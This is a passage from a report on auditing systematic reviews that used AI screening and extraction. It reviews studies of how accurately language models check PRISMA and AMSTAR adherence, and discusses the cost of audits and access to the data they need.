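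Reading the rejections that the model was least sure about should turn up more missed studies per hour than reading a random sample, if the model's confidence scores predict its errors. But a model that has misunderstood a criterion can be wrong with high confidence. In the test by Liu and colleagues described earlier, rescreening the low-confidence decisions with a larger model barely improved the results. If the panel reads the 500 least certain rejections and finds no missed studies, it would still need a random sample of the other 9,000 to put an upper limit on the number missed among them.

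To audit data extraction, the panel should extract the main outcome again from the original articles. In the falls review, this means four numbers per trial (the number of people and the number of fallers in each group), or 160 in all. At the 2.5% rate of major errors in the *Annals* trial, about four of the 160 would be seriously wrong. If there isn't time to check them all, the panel can start with the trials that have the most weight in the meta-analysis.

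A trial's weight can reveal an error. Suppose the review also combines balance scores, and the model enters a trial's standard error as its standard deviation. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so with 100 people per group the trial appears ten times as precise as it is and gets 100 times its proper weight. The opposite mistake gives a trial almost no weight. The panel should therefore check any trial whose weight seems far too high or too low for its size. It should also open some of the articles for which the table lists an outcome as "not reported", since omissions were the most common error in the *Annals* trial.

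### Language models as auditors

Checking an article against PRISMA or AMSTAR is repetitive work that a language model can do within a few minutes. The models tested so far have often been too lenient. Forero, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Analyses of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines*, gave 20 acupuncture reviews to the free versions of four chatbots. Experts had put the reviews' average adherence to PRISMA at 61%, while the chatbots put it between 84% and 91%.

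In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on ten emergency medicine reviews that people had already assessed item by item. When the instructions included the checklist, the models judged 71% to 83% of items correctly and cost 0.2 to 60 cents per review. Without the checklist, average accuracy fell to 45%.

The team then ran one model, Qwen3-Max, on 120 rehabilitation reviews. It correctly identified 95% of the items that the reviews reported but only 49% of those they omitted, and the main purpose of the check is to find omissions. Fifteen reviews didn't adequately describe how studies were selected, which is where reviewers should disclose that AI did the screening, and the model rated 14 of them as adequate. It was better at detecting a missing account of excluded studies, which it did in 78 of 101 cases.

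GPT-5 showed the opposite trade-off in the ten-review test, catching 86% of omissions but recognising only 77% of the items that were present. The typical review in the dataset reported 28 of the 41 items that PRISMA requires in the main text. For such a review, Qwen3-Max would flag about eight items, six of them truly missing, and GPT-5 about 17, with 11 truly missing. GPT-5's mistakes do less harm, because an editor can dismiss a false alarm by finding the passage in the article but won't look for an omission that nobody has flagged, though GPT-5's figures come from only ten reviews.

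Results vary more for AMSTAR, which requires more judgement than PRISMA. *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues) compared ratings of 112 reviews by models from 2023 and 2024 with the ratings two surgeons had agreed on. The models matched 53% to 74% of the agreed AMSTAR ratings and 63% to 70% of the PRISMA ratings, while each surgeon alone matched about 89% for both tools.

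Pairing one surgeon with a model did better. The team accepted every rating on which the two agreed and left the rest for a second person. The accepted ratings were 91% to 95% accurate for AMSTAR and 89% to 96% for PRISMA, and the second person rated only about a quarter to a third of the items. These figures somewhat overstate the pairs' accuracy, because the surgeon in each pair had also helped to set the consensus ratings used to measure it. If the surgeon and the model both overlook an omission, the second person never sees it.

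Zhou and Hu (2025), in *Can AI assess literature like experts?*, report "moderately high" consistency between human AMSTAR 2 ratings and those of two models, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, for 31 reviews. Across all the appraisal tools they tested, the models took 33 seconds per article and people took 26 minutes. They measured consistency with entropy:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here *pⱼ* is the share of the three raters who chose answer *j*. Entropy is 0 if all three agree, 0.92 if one disagrees, and 1.58 if all give different answers. The average for AMSTAR 2 was 0.70, so the raters must have disagreed on between 44% and 76% of items, which is much less consistent than the label suggests.

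In the eating disorder study, Lloyd and colleagues report much better results. Claude Sonnet 4's AMSTAR 2 ratings were correct for 371 of 384 items (96.6%). The model is newer than those in the other two AMSTAR tests, and the team gave it any available protocols and supplements as well as the articles. The people checking its ratings may also have judged the model's answers instead of first rating the reviews themselves, which would tend to raise agreement.

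Checklists can't show which relevant records the model rejected, but a second model could also help find them. The panel could have another company's model screen all 9,500 rejections and then read only the ones it would have kept. If it kept 5%, the panel would have 475 abstracts to read, which would take about four hours. This would miss any relevant study that both models rejected, so the panel would still need to check a random sample of the records both rejected to estimate how many relevant studies are among them.

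### Access and cost

Outsiders often can't get the material they need for an audit. *Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI* tested its system on only four reviews, partly because detailed human screening decisions were seldom available for others. Journals could solve this for new reviews by requiring teams to submit their decision logs with the manuscript. Publishers may own the copyright in the abstracts, but the log only needs to list record identifiers, decisions and reasons. An auditor with database access can use the identifiers to look up the abstracts.

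Full texts are harder to share. Kataoka and colleagues had human PRISMA ratings for 257 reviews, but only 108 had licences that allowed public release as a test set. Someone re-extracting data from the 40 falls trials needs all 40 articles, and some will be behind paywalls. An auditor who wants a language model to read the articles also has to check whether the licences allow uploading.

If the vendor of a closed product advertises 97% sensitivity but doesn't publish the test records, nobody else can recalculate the figure or see whether the test resembled the review in question. An auditor can still test the claim without the model's code by sending the vendor a set of records, keeping the correct answers secret, and scoring the decisions that come back. The records should come from a recent or unpublished review, to avoid testing the model on answers that were in its training data. The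 auditor also needs some assurance that the vendor ran the same version that its customers use, without people correcting the output. Outsiders can test an unreleased system, such as otto-SR, only if its developers agree to take part.

Somebody also has to pay for the auditor's time. Journals rely heavily on unpaid reviewers, who are unlikely to read 6,000 rejected abstracts. The review team could reasonably fund the audit because using AI saved it time, but an auditor the team chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A funder or guideline body would be more independent, and a guideline body has a direct interest in the audit because its advice depends on the review.

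A journal could limit the time it spends on audits by checking the arithmetic and PRISMA checklist for every submission, and choosing one in twenty at random for a 50-hour audit of the rejected records. The audits would average 2.5 hours per submission, the same as reading 300 rejected records from every submission. Most reviews would not have their rejected records audited, but every team would have to keep a complete log in case the journal chose its review.
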